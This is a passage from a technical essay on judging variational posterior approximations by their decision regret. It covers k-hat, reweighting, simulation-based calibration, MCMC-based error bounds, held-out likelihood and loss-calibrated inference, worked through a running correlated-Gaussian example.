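A low k-hat supports reweighting the draws from $q$, but does not by itself justify using $q$ unweighted. The forward-KL fit in the table has an index of 0.47, below even the stricter threshold of 0.5. But $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent under this fit, so in the control problem the controller still does nothing and has a regret of 0.81. With reweighted draws, it would find an action close to the best one. Yao and colleagues recommend reweighting whenever k-hat is below 0.7, and this example supports that advice.

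The weights also provide no information about regions where $q$ has zero probability. In the follow-up-test example, $q$ leaves out the top 1 per cent of values and keeps the rest in proportion. All the weights are then equal, so they would not reveal the omission however many draws were taken. Reweighting leaves the estimated loss from skipping the test at zero, and the regret stays at 9.

The weights also cannot reveal a third kind of failure, a poorly fitting model, because they compare $q$ with the exact posterior under the fitted model. Training with the ELBO can even improve k-hat by making the model worse. When the analyst in the previous section estimated the noise variance by maximising the ELBO, the posterior correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and the tail index fell with it, from a value that fails every threshold to one that passes them all. The diagnostic is better still for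 a VAE whose posterior has collapsed onto the prior, because the weights are equal even though the latent variable is useless.

Lopez and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. They report the median k-hat over 64 observations, using 5,000 draws for each. In the probabilistic PCA experiment with five particles, k-hat was 0.54 for the VAE and 0.53 for IWAE, but the VAE's error in the posterior probability was three times IWAE's. In the gene experiment, k-hat was 0.71 for the VAE and 0.69 for the $\chi$-VAE, but the VAE's error in the false discovery rate was more than twenty times the $\chi$-VAE's. Lopez and colleagues caution that k-hat values are not comparable between models, since each measures only how well a $q$ suits its own model.

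### A high k-hat with a good decision

The opposite mismatch is common when there are many unknowns, because $k$ depends on the combination of them whose variance is most underestimated. Suppose 100 unknowns each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The mean-field fit gives each unknown a variance of 0.91, which is accurate enough for most decisions about one of them. But it gives their average only 8 per cent of its true variance, and the tail index is 0.92. Rejecting this $q$ would be needlessly strict for a decision about a single unknown, although it would be right for one about the average.

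In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024) met a similar problem when estimating the distances of exploding stars from their changing brightness. Their model has 28 unknowns per star, 24 of which describe leftover variation in the star's light that affects the distance estimate only indirectly. For each of 157 real supernovae, they fitted a $q$ with a full covariance matrix, computed k-hat from 5,000 draws, and compared it with the difference between the median distances under $q$ and under MCMC. K-hat appeared unrelated to this difference, and they concluded that it was not effective for judging their distance estimates.

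That is a fair practical complaint, but it does not mean that k-hat was wrong for the joint posterior. In the running example, $k$ is 0.9 and the median of $z_1$ is exactly right. There was also little variation for k-hat to predict, because the differences clustered around zero and some of their scatter was simulation noise. With the effective sample sizes that Uzsoy and colleagues report, an MCMC median is uncertain by roughly 3 to 6 per cent of a posterior standard deviation. Their result provides little evidence about decisions that depend on the width or tails of the distance posterior.

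The results of the digit experiment are more mixed. K-hat was about 1 or higher, and reweighting lowered the accuracy from at least 95 per cent to around 60, so the diagnostic correctly indicated that the weights were unusable. But Yao and colleagues also expect the plug-in estimate to have a larger error than the reweighted one when k-hat exceeds 0.7, and here the plug-in estimate was much better.

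This is partly because the plug-in estimate used a classifier trained on labels, and because accuracy does not penalise overconfidence. Lopez and colleagues also used the raw weights, whereas Yao and colleagues assume Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted distribution to make them less variable. Smoothing might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but probably not most of it with a k-hat that high. A high k-hat means the weights are unreliable, but it does not show whether the plug-in decision is good.

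### Does maximising the ELBO give better weights?

Lopez and colleagues argue that a $q$ fitted with the ELBO is too narrow to be a good source of draws for importance sampling. By contrast, *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* uses the ELBO rather than the forward KL, partly because the likelihood is available, which makes the ELBO easy to compute, and partly because mode-seeking supposedly gives "better-behaved" weights. The first reason is sound, but the appendix cited for the second defines the reweighted estimator without comparing the two objectives.

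In theory, the forward KL is better because the number of draws in the theorem grows with $e^{\text{KL}(p\|q)}$, and the forward-KL fit by definition minimizes that exponent within a given family. In the running example, it also lowers the tail index from 0.90 to 0.47.

The experimental results are more mixed. When Lopez and colleagues held the probabilistic PCA models fixed and changed only $q$, the ELBO-fitted distribution had a k-hat above 0.7 on the models trained by IWAE, wake-wake and the $\chi$-VAE. The chi-square fit and the mixture of proposals did best. But the forward-KL fit was worse than they had expected, and with five particles wake-wake's k-hat on its own model was 0.66, higher than the VAE's 0.54. Wake-wake has to estimate the forward KL by reweighting draws from a $q$ that may still be poor, so the fit can miss the optimum. The design paper's alternative avoids this weakness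 because it fits $q$ directly to simulated pairs of parameters and data, without weights, so wake-wake's difficulty is not a good argument for choosing the ELBO over that alternative.

The weights of a narrow $q$ can also look well behaved when they are not, because none of its draws land in the regions where $q$ differs from the posterior, as in the follow-up-test example.

The design paper's control problems give some cause for concern. They use 40 draws from $q$ per simulated data set, and they include constraints that must hold with a probability of 80 or 90 per cent, so the tails matter. In the drug-dosing problem, a single measured concentration depends on three parameters that are independent under the prior, and they are still independent under $q$ after the measurement. The running example has the same structure, and there one measurement made two independent unknowns strongly correlated.

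In the stocking problem, the best order depends on the 95th percentile of $z_1$, which is 1.645. The chance that at least one of 40 draws exceeds that value is 0.3 per cent for the reverse-KL fit and 87 per cent for the forward-KL fit. Reweighting does not change the draws' values, so the estimated percentile cannot exceed the largest draw, which averages 0.94 for the reverse-KL fit.

The dosing problem may still be much milder than this. The measurement could be too noisy to create strong correlations, and the network that outputs $q$ limits how small each standard deviation can be. Computing k-hat would help settle the matter, but the 40 draws are too few, because they would leave only eight weights for the Pareto fit and a threshold of 0.38. A few thousand additional draws for a sample of the simulated data sets would be enough, and the analyst could use them without solving the control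 problem again.

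## Calibration checks on simulated data and on the quantity that matters

K-hat is a single measure for the whole of $q$, so a bad value does not show which unknown $q$ approximates badly or in which direction. An analyst who simulates the data knows the true values of the unknowns and can count how often intervals from $q$ contain them.

### Where the true values fall

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced the usual form of this check, building on a 2006 proposal by Cook, Gelman and Rubin. It works as follows:

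1. Draw true values for the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model, given those values.
3. Fit $q$ to the simulated data as if they were real.
4. Record the quantile of the true value, which is the probability that $q$ gives to smaller values.
5. Repeat many times and compare the recorded quantiles with a uniform distribution.

The first two steps draw a pair from $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$, which equals $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$. Given the simulated data, the true value is therefore a draw from the exact posterior. If $q$ matches that posterior, the true value is equally likely to land in any tenth of $q$'s probability mass, so its quantiles under $q$ are uniform across simulations.

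In the running example, the exact posterior has the same covariance matrix whatever the measurement, and $q$ always has the right mean $m$. The distance $z_1-m$ therefore has standard deviation 1, while $q$ gives it 0.436. The 95 per cent interval from $q$ extends $1.96\times0.436=0.854$ either side of $m$, so it contains the true value with probability

$$P(|z_1-m|<0.854)=2\Phi(0.854)-1=2\times0.8035-1=0.61.$$

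The other 39 per cent of true values lie outside the interval, half on each side. The density of the quantile $u$ is

$$0.436\,\exp\!\left(0.405\,[\Phi^{-1}(u)]^2\right),$$

which is below 1 in the middle and grows without limit at both ends. About 29 per cent of the true values land in the lowest tenth of $q$ and another 29 per cent in the highest, but only about 4 per cent in each of the two middle tenths. A histogram of the quantiles is shaped like a U.

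Twenty simulations are usually enough to detect an error this large. The probability that at least five of the 20 true values fall outside their 95 per cent intervals is 0.94, compared with 0.003 if $q$ were exact.

A $q$ with too much variance produces a hump in the middle instead, and a $q$ whose centre is always too high piles the quantiles up at the low end. A U-shape can also occur when the centre of $q$ is too high for some simulated data sets and too low for others, which pushes more true values into the tails. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, found this when they fitted a mean-field Gaussian to the eight-schools model and compared it with MCMC.

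### A test for the centre alone

Yao and colleagues expected most variational fits to fail a test of uniformity, so they adapted the check to test only whether the histogram is symmetric. They compared the quantiles $u$ with $1-u$ in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. An asymmetric histogram indicates that $q$ has a biased centre.

This test does not detect missing variance, because the U-shaped histogram that missing variance produces is symmetric. The mean-field fit in the running example would pass however many simulations were run. In their linear regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations, Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and displayed the results for two coefficients and the noise level. The two coefficients passed, and the test correctly found that $q$ overestimates the noise. The missing variance was visible in the U-shaped histograms, so an analyst who runs this version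 should look at the histograms as well as the test result.

### Errors that single variables hide

Checking each unknown separately can miss the errors that matter most for control. In the running example, the forward-KL fit passes this check because it gives each unknown the right variance, but it omits the correlation between them, so the controller does nothing. Applying the same check to the sum and difference of the unknowns reveals the error. The 95 per cent interval for the sum contains the true value only 84 per cent of the time, while the interval for the difference almost always does.

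In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) tested this case with a correlation of 0.8. Each variable passed the check on its own, but the sum, the difference and the product failed fairly quickly, and the joint likelihood of the data failed first. To check the likelihood, the analyst computes $p(x\mid z)$ at the true value and at draws from $q$, then ranks the true value's likelihood among the others.

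Checking the likelihood also detects an approximation that ignores the data. If $q$ is always the prior, the true value is a draw from $q$, so any quantity that depends only on the unknowns passes the check. But draws from the prior usually fit the simulated data worse than the true value does, so the likelihood of the true value ranks too high. Modrák and colleagues found large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. But when the approximation ignored only one data point out of 20, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations.

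Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images*, deal with the same loophole differently. They trained a neural network on simulated telescope images to infer the positions, brightness and shapes of stars and galaxies. Besides counting how often intervals contain the truth, they plot each 90 per cent interval against the true value. Good intervals are short and follow the diagonal, while intervals from the prior would cover the same range whatever the truth was. The network's 90 per cent intervals contained the true position about 94 per cent of the time, but they contained the true values of the two measures of a galaxy's shape only 74 and 77 per cent of the time. Coverage was this low even though the network was trained with the forward KL, so that objective does not guarantee enough variance for every quantity.

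A check on the likelihood can also miss errors. In the running example, the likelihood depends only on $z_1-z_2$, so a $q$ with the right distribution for the difference would pass even if it gave the sum almost no variance. Modrák and colleagues prove that checking the density ratio $p(z\mid x)/q(z\mid x)$ would detect any error, but computing it requires the exact posterior. It is more practical to check the quantity that enters the loss. For the shop, that is $z_1$, and the relevant part of its histogram is the share of true values above the 95th percentile of $q$, which should be 5 per cent but is 24 per cent.

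Calibration checks on simulated data cannot reveal that a model fits badly, whichever quantity they check, because the simulated data come from the model itself. For example, when data are simulated from the fitted model whose noise variance the ELBO inflated to 3.25, coverage for $z_1$ is 93 per cent, close to the nominal 95, but the control decision is as bad as before.

### The data in hand

The check averages over all the data sets that are plausible under the prior. Even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only on this average, not for each parameter value (*Bayesian Workflow*, 2020). An analyst may therefore learn little about the one data set they have. Suppose $q$ is exact for 98 per cent of simulated data sets and has the running example's error for the other 2 per cent. The average coverage is $0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.61=0.943$. With 1,000 simulations the standard error is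 0.007, about the same as the shortfall from 0.95, so the check would probably miss the error even if the real data belong to the 2 per cent.

Yao and colleagues found a related problem in a model that uses 7,129 gene measurements to classify leukaemia in 72 patients. For one gene's coefficient, the exact posterior had two modes, but $q$ was little more than a spike at zero. The symmetry test detected no bias because the coefficient's prior is symmetric around zero, so the errors from underestimating the magnitude of large positive and large negative values cancel out.

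Cai and colleagues show that even exact inference fails the check if the true values are drawn from the posterior given the real data and the other steps are left unchanged. Suppose there is one unknown with prior $N(0,1)$ and one observation $y$ with noise variance 1. The exact posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$. New data simulated from posterior draws have mean $y/2$, and fitting the model to the new data alone shrinks the estimate towards zero a second time, to an average of $y/4$. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the distance from the new estimate to the true value has mean $0.35y$ and standard deviation 0.87, whereas a calibrated method should give 0 and 1.

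The failure may be milder in a hierarchical model with many groups. Cai and colleagues argue that if the data determine the distribution of group effects precisely, posterior draws for all the groups together look much like draws from the prior. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (Savitsky and Gershunskaya, 2024) deals with a setting closer to this one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses mean-field inference for monthly employment estimates in many combinations of industry and region, because MCMC can take too long for the publication schedule. Savitsky and Gershunskaya treat draws from $q$ as the truth, simulate new data from them and refit the model to find and correct errors in the intervals.

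*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee by fitting the model to the real and simulated data together. The posterior given the real data then acts as the prior for the simulated data, so the original proof applies again. In a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, this check detected a problem that the ordinary check missed even with many simulations. In a predator–prey model, the ordinary check reported a problem at parameter values that the real data had ruled out.

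Each refit now handles about twice as much data, and the result describes the posterior given both data sets. The first step also needs posterior draws, which usually come from the method under test. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased method would be consistent with itself and pass. The mean-field fit comes fairly close. In the running example, suppose the real measurement is zero and the simulated data are a second measurement of the same difference. The refitted $q$ has variance 0.10 for $z_1$:

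| Source of the true values | Coverage of the refitted 95% interval for $z_1$ |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 47% |
| $q$ itself | 91% |

Draws from $q$ and the refitted $q$ both have too little spread, so the two errors nearly cancel. An analyst would need a few hundred refits to reliably distinguish 91 per cent from 95, whereas the ordinary check needed about 20. Draws from a long MCMC run would reveal the error immediately, but an analyst who has them can compare them with $q$ directly.

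The ordinary check takes little compute for a VAE, since each refit is one pass through the encoder. The combined version is harder to apply to a VAE because a standard encoder accepts only one observation at a time.

### Bounds on the error in one summary

Wang, Kasprzak and Huggins (2023), in *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations*, run many short MCMC chains from independent draws from $q$, without waiting for them to converge. Each step moves the chains' distribution towards the exact posterior, so if a summary such as a variance changes during the run, its value under $q$ was wrong. The size of the change is a lower bound on that error, provided that the error never grows or changes sign during the run.

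This is easy to calculate for the running example with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws each unknown in turn from its exact distribution given the other. If $z_2$ has variance $v$, then $z_1$ has variance $0.81v+0.19$ after it is redrawn. The variance of $z_1$ starts at 0.19 and rises to 0.34 after one sweep through both unknowns, 0.88 after five and 0.985 after ten. The lower bounds on the error in the variance are 0.15, 0.69 and 0.80, and the true error is 0.81. The mean stays at zero throughout, so the diagnostic correctly shows that the mean is accurate and the variance is not.

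It can also target a quantile, which determines the shop's order. After ten sweeps, the 95th percentile has moved from 0.717 to 1.63, which would raise the order from 1,072 to 1,163 units.

Wang and colleagues use more general samplers, which don't need the exact conditional distributions. For most of these, they recommend 50 times as many steps as the cube root of the number of unknowns. They use 386 chains, enough to estimate each mean to within about a tenth of a standard deviation and each variance to within about 15 per cent. Because these errors come from simulation noise, the bound they report is whichever end of a confidence interval is nearer zero. In three real-data examples, the diagnostic took between 2 and 28 per cent as many gradient evaluations as the variational fit.

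If the chains barely move, the lower bound is close to zero even when $q$ is a very poor approximation. Wang and colleagues therefore also compute the correlation between each chain's starting and final values, which should be near zero. In the Gibbs example it is 0.52 for $z_2$ after one sweep and 0.05 after ten. The correlation does not detect a missed mode when the modes are well separated. If $q$ covers only one of the modes at −5 and 5, every chain mixes well around that mode and none reaches the other. The method is also impractical when the analyst can make only a few passes through the data.

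A lower bound can show only that $q$ is inaccurate. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, provide upper bounds on the errors in means and uncertainty estimates, which the analyst can compute from variational objectives and simple Monte Carlo. A small KL divergence is not enough to guarantee that these errors are small. For example, suppose $q$ is $N(0,1)$ and the exact posterior is a mixture with 99 per cent of its mass on $q$ and 1 per cent on $N(100,1)$. The reverse KL is at most 0.010, but the posterior has mean 1 and variance 100.

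The bounds rely on the 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The error in any mean or standard deviation is at most this distance. In the running example the distance is 0.95, while the actual errors in the mean and standard deviation of $z_1$ are 0 and 0.56. An analyst has to use a computed upper bound on the distance, which is looser. Wang and colleagues tested such bounds on Gaussian posteriors with a correlation of 0.7 and found them too large by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The bounds were unavailable whenever k-hat exceeded 0.7, as it usually would in the running example.

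### Why better predictions can come from a worse posterior

Researchers often compare approximations by their log-likelihood on held-out data, which estimates how close the predictive density is to the true distribution of the data. An analyst checking $q$ wants to know how close $q$ is to the exact posterior, and these two distances can differ even when the model is correct.

Suppose test data are repeated measurements of the running example's $z_1+z_2$, with noise variance 4. The predictive variance is 7.8 under the exact posterior and 4.38 under $q$. If the true sum is $t$, the expected log density of a test point is higher under $q$ by

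$$\tfrac12\log\frac{7.8}{4.38}-\frac{4+t^2}{2}\left(\frac1{4.38}-\frac1{7.8}\right)=0.088-0.050\,t^2.$$

This is positive when $t$ lies within 1.33 of zero, which has probability 0.50 under the exact posterior. So the overconfident approximation scores better on held-out data half the time. A larger test set makes no difference, because all the measurements share the same $t$. But the exact posterior scores 0.10 higher on average over many data points with their own latent variables, as calculated earlier.

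When the model is wrong, that averaging no longer guarantees the right ranking. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to 100 points whose noise was larger than the model assumed and varied with the input. A mean-field approximation almost matched the exact posterior. Inflating its variance raised the test log-likelihood, because the predictions covered the noise better, but moved the approximation away from the posterior. The exact 95 per cent interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the highest test log-likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99, so an analyst who selected it would no longer conclude that there was a relationship.

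Held-out log-likelihood can also favor an approximation with too little variance. In a logistic regression with correlated inputs, Yao and colleagues found that such a mean-field $q$ scored higher than the exact posterior. As the correlation increased, the approximation got worse, but its score rose because prediction became easier. Held-out log-likelihood is still a sensible measure when the goal is prediction under that score. Deshpande and colleagues object to using it to measure posterior accuracy, and suggest comparing approximations with established MCMC methods when the computing budget allows.

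### Measuring the regret directly

For a known decision, the analyst can estimate regret on a random sample of real data points. For each point, the analyst runs long MCMC with the model frozen, then finds the best action under $q$ and the best action under the MCMC draws. The estimated regret is the difference between the two actions' average losses over those draws.

One MCMC run serves any number of decisions. For the running example with 1,000 independent draws, the check would give roughly these results:

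| Decision | Action from $q$ | Action from MCMC | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate $z_1$, squared error | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Stock for demand, in hundreds of units | 0.72 | 1.64 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Take a precaution against $z_1>1$ | Skip | Take | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| Choose $a$ to cancel $z_1$ with $az_2$ | 0 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The same $q$ fails simulation-based calibration, with 61 per cent coverage, but it is adequate for the first decision because its regret there is zero. The analyst should also compare the loss predicted under $q$ with the loss under the MCMC draws, because the two can differ even when the regret is zero, as they do here.

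Choosing the MCMC action and evaluating it on the same draws slightly exaggerates the regret, because the action was optimized for those draws. With 1,000 draws the exaggeration is about 0.0002 for the stocking decision. With 40 draws it would be about 0.006. In that case it would be better to run the chain longer, choose the action on one half of the draws, and evaluate it on the other half.

A random sample can miss rare cases with large losses. If 100 sampled cases show no regret, up to 3 per cent of all cases could still have regret, at the 95 per cent confidence level. It makes sense to add cases where the decision is close or a mistake would cause a large loss, and to report them separately. The MCMC runs also need convergence checks, since a chain stuck in the same mode as $q$ would show no regret.

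This check still assumes the fitted model is correct. With the noise variance estimated at 3.25, the controller's regret from doing nothing would appear to be 0.19 instead of 0.81, because the fitted model understates how well $z_2$ can cancel $z_1$. Only real outcomes can reveal that difference. A shop's sales records will show if it runs out far more often than predicted, whether the cause is $q$ or the model.

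## Ways to correct the decision and what each one repairs

An analyst who finds a large regret can reweight the draws from $q$, as in Lopez and colleagues' three-step procedure, or use MCMC for the decisions that matter. If the weights are unstable and MCMC is too slow, the analyst can change the divergence, add the loss to the objective, widen the intervals afterwards, or replace the covariance matrix. These corrections improve different decisions, and some make other decisions worse.

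### Changing the divergence

Margossian and colleagues compare the mean-field Gaussians that different divergences produce when the posterior is a correlated Gaussian. Besides the two KL divergences, they consider the $\alpha$-divergences from the work on Thompson sampling, which they call Rényi divergences $R_\alpha$. They also consider score-based divergences, which compare the gradients of $\log q$ and $\log p$. The reverse version, $S(q\,\|\,p)$, averages the squared difference between the gradients under $q$, and the forward version, $S(p\,\|\,q)$, averages it under the exact posterior. For $0<\alpha_1<\alpha_2<1$, they prove that

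$$S(q\,\|\,p)\prec \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\prec R_{\alpha_1}\prec R_{\alpha_2}\prec \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\prec S(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $A\prec B$ means that minimising $B$ gives every unknown at least as much variance as minimising $A$ does, and gives at least one of them strictly more. All these fits have the right mean.

The variances of a Rényi fit have no closed formula in general, but they satisfy

$$\Psi_{ii}^{-1}=\left(\left[\alpha\Psi+(1-\alpha)\Sigma\right]^{-1}\right)_{ii}.$$

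In the running example, both variances equal the same value $v$, and the condition reduces to $\alpha v^2+(1-2\alpha)v-0.19(1-\alpha)=0$. The solution rises from 0.19 at $\alpha=0$ to 1 at $\alpha=1$. The next table gives the regret of the stocking decision for $z_1$ and the regret if the same lopsided costs applied to $z_1-z_2$ instead.

| Divergence minimised | Variance of each unknown | Variance of $z_1-z_2$ | Regret, stocking for $z_1$ | Regret, same costs for $z_1-z_2$ |
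|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| Rényi, $\alpha=1/2$ | 0.436 | 0.87 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | 3.62 | 0.012 | 0.110 |

The exact variances are 1 for each unknown and 0.2 for the difference. Switching from the reverse KL to the forward KL removes the regret for $z_1$ but creates almost as much for $z_1-z_2$, whose variance under $q$ is now ten times too large. In the control problem, the regret is 0.81 in every row because each $q$ treats the unknowns as independent.

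With $\alpha=1/2$ the generalised variance is exactly right, since $0.436^2=0.19$. The same holds for any two correlated Gaussian unknowns. Margossian and colleagues show that with more unknowns, some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 still matches the generalised variance, but its value depends on $\Sigma$, which the analyst does not know.

The score-based divergences can also give a variance of zero or infinity, which Margossian and colleagues call variational collapse. Suppose three unknowns each have variance 1, the first has correlation 0.84 with each of the others, and those two have correlation 0.5 with each other. Minimising the forward score-based divergence then gives the first unknown infinite variance. If the same numbers are instead the entries of the precision matrix, minimising the reverse divergence gives the first unknown zero variance.

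The forward KL is hard to minimise because it is an average under the posterior. Expectation propagation is a common substitute. It writes $q$ as the product of the prior and one simple factor for each likelihood term. At each step it replaces one factor with the true likelihood term, then refits $q$ to match the mean and variance of the resulting distribution. Each step minimises the forward KL to that distribution, but the whole procedure does not necessarily minimise the forward KL to the posterior.

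The usual expectation is that this method gives too much variance, if anything. Stephenson and Broderick, in *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, show that it can also give too little. They drew 100 points from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means of 2 and 5, and used expectation propagation to estimate the means. The posterior had two well-separated modes, and $q$ settled on one of them. When the two means were closer together, $q$ sat between the modes. (The modes differ only in which component comes first, so missing one does little harm here. Missing one of two modes that differ in substance would matter more.)

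They explain this by the shape of $q$. For a posterior made of two identical symmetric halves, they prove that if $\log q$ is concave, as it is for a Gaussian, centering $q$ midway between the modes gives a forward KL at least as low as centering it on one mode. If $\log q$ is convex, centering $q$ on one mode gives a forward KL at least as low as centering it midway. No density on the whole line has a convex logarithm everywhere, so the convex result is only a guide. But their $q$ for the means was a Student's t distribution, whose logarithm is convex in the tails, and this may be why it behaved differently from a Gaussian.

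### Putting the loss into the objective

A mean-field $q$ cannot be right about everything, so it seems sensible to make it accurate where the decision needs accuracy. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani proposed this in 2011 under the name of loss-calibrated inference. Let $u(z,a)\ge0$ be the utility of action $a$, so that larger values are better, and let $G(a)$ be its expectation under the exact posterior. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral and applying Jensen's inequality gives

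$$\log G(a)=\log\int q(z)\,\frac{p(z\mid x)\,u(z,a)}{q(z)}\,dz\;\ge\;-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(z,a)].$$

Adding $\log p(x)$ to both sides turns the first term on the right into the ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}(q)+\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(z,a)]\;\le\;\log p(x)+\log G(a).$$

(Kuśmierczyk and colleagues omit $\log p(x)$ from this bound, which is harmless while the model is fixed, but not when the analyst also learns the model.) The algorithm alternates between improving $q$ for the current action and picking the action with the largest $\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(z,a)]$.

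The gap between the two sides is a reverse KL divergence from $q$ to the distribution proportional to $p(z\mid x)\,u(z,a)$. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, call this distribution the utility-weighted posterior. If $q$ could match it for every action, the bound would be exact and the analyst would find the Bayes action. With a restricted $q$, the gap differs between actions, so the action with the highest bound may not be the best one.

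The precaution decision shows how this can go wrong. Taking the precaution has a loss of 1, and skipping it has a loss of 20 if $z_1>1$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each loss from a constant $M$, here 21, gives a utility of 20 for taking the precaution and either 1 or 21 for skipping it. The exact expected utility of skipping is 17.8, so taking the precaution is the better choice. Under the ordinary mean-field fit, however, the expected log utility is 2.996 for taking the precaution and 3.011 for skipping it, so the algorithm selects skipping and refits $q$ for that choice. The utility-weighted posterior gives little weight to states where skipping has a large loss, so the mean of $z_1$ moves to −0.09 and its variance falls from 0.19 to 0.17. The probability that $z_1>1$ falls from 0.011 to 0.004, even further from the exact value of 0.159. Refitting therefore makes the wrong action look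 safer and leaves the regret at 2.17.

The result depends on $M$. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that adding a constant to every utility weakens the effect of the loss on $q$, and that the effect is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero. Here the lowest utility is zero when $M=20$. Skipping then has a log utility of minus infinity in the bad case, so its expected log utility is minus infinity under any Gaussian $q$, and the analyst correctly takes the precaution. But the analyst would take it however unlikely the bad case was. If the loss in the bad case were only 5 and $M$ were 5, skipping would be better, but the analyst would still take the precaution, with a regret of 0.21.

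Morais and Pillow describe a similar failure in a stylised problem about a nuclear reactor. Noisy temperature readings produce a posterior with two modes, and the smaller one corresponds to a meltdown. The best action is to shut the reactor down, but ordinary variational inference, ordinary expectation propagation and loss-calibrated variational inference all lead to leaving it running. Morais and Pillow's method, which treats the utility as one more factor in expectation propagation, leads to a shutdown, although they admit that its $q$ looks like a poor approximation of the posterior. In their simulations of classification with unequal losses, loss calibration produced modest gains.

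### Continuous decisions and unbounded losses

The early versions handled only a finite set of actions. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the method to continuous actions, such as how much to stock. Many relevant losses have no upper limit, so no $M$ keeps every utility $M-L$ positive. They suggest setting $M$ to a high quantile of the losses from an ordinary fit and replacing $\log(M-L)$ with $\log M-L/M$, though this replacement can violate the bound. They also propose using the utility $e^{-L/M}$ instead. When the loss depends directly on $z$, both versions subtract $\mathbb{E}_q[L]/M$ from the ELBO.

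They report small, consistent gains over standard mean-field inference:

- In the eight-schools model, with a pinball loss that penalised overestimates more heavily, the average loss fell by 1 per cent. They measured it on the data used for fitting, because the data set is so small.
- On a table of how often 1,000 Last.fm users had listened to 100 artists, they fitted half of the entries and predicted the rest. The average loss fell by 1 to 4 per cent, depending on the loss function. Standard inference was about ten times faster.

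Despite these gains, the formula suggests that the method reduces the variance further instead of restoring what is missing. For a Gaussian $q$, the shop minimises its expected loss under $q$ by ordering the 95th percentile of $q$, and that loss is 0.103 times the standard deviation of $q$. Subtracting it from the ELBO therefore favours a narrower $q$. If $M$ is 0.175, the shop's actual average loss, the standard deviation falls from 0.436 to 0.383. The order falls from 1,072 units to 1,063, further from the best order of 1,164, and the regret rises from 0.072 to 0.089. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also saw the variances shrink slightly in the eight-schools model. Their gains there probably came from a shift in the centre of $q$ towards a region where the posterior has more mass.

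### Learning the model with a loss-adapted objective

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues say their objective improves a specific decision "by making the variational bound worse". That trade-off is reasonable when the model is fixed. If the same objective also trains the model, it can bias the parameters, even when $q$ is flexible enough to be exact. When $q$ is exact, the right-hand side of the bound is $\log p_\theta(x)+\log G_\theta(a)$, and the second term favours parameters that make the chosen action look good.

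Return to the analyst who estimates the noise variance $s$ from many data points, where the true value is 0.211. This time $q$ has a full covariance matrix, so the ordinary ELBO would give the right answer. Suppose the decision is to estimate $z_1-z_2$ under squared error. For the best $q$ and the best estimate, subtracting $\mathbb{E}_q[L]/M$ lowers the average objective by

$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{2V(s)}{M}\right),\qquad V(s)=\frac{3.8\,s}{3.8+s},$$

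where $V(s)$ is the posterior variance of the difference under the model. With $M=1$, this penalty is 0.17 at the true noise variance and zero at $s=0$. Moving to $s=0$ lowers the average log evidence by less than 0.001, so the objective selects a model with no measurement noise at all, as it does for any $M$ below about 137. The analyst then expects an error of zero, when the average squared error is really 0.211.

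The error in the action is small here, but the same model would provide no uncertainty for a threshold decision. Analysts can avoid the problem by training the model without the loss, freezing it, and then adapting $q$. Lopez and colleagues' procedure follows the same order.

### Correcting predictions after fitting

Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, have a different objection. A loss-calibrated fit serves only one loss function, so the analyst has to repeat the whole inference whenever the loss changes, and they find it unappealing to revise a posterior when neither the prior nor the data has changed. Their method leaves the posterior alone. It trains a second network to output corrected class probabilities $r(y\mid x)$, using unlabelled inputs and the objective

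$$\mathbb{E}_r[\log u(a,y)]-\text{KL}\big(r(y\mid x)\,\|\,\tilde p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the predictive distribution from the approximate posterior. This is the earlier bound with a prediction in place of the latent variables.

In one test, they fitted a small network to 90 examples of one class and 10 of another, with a loss of 1 for missing the rare class and 0.1 for a false alarm. With variational inference, the correction lowered the average loss over ten simulated data sets from 0.019 to 0.016, but the standard deviation across data sets was about 0.01. The gains were clearer in their larger experiments on deliberately rotated photographs, mislabelled images and street scenes. Those experiments used posteriors from a form of MCMC, so they provide little evidence about repairing variational ones.

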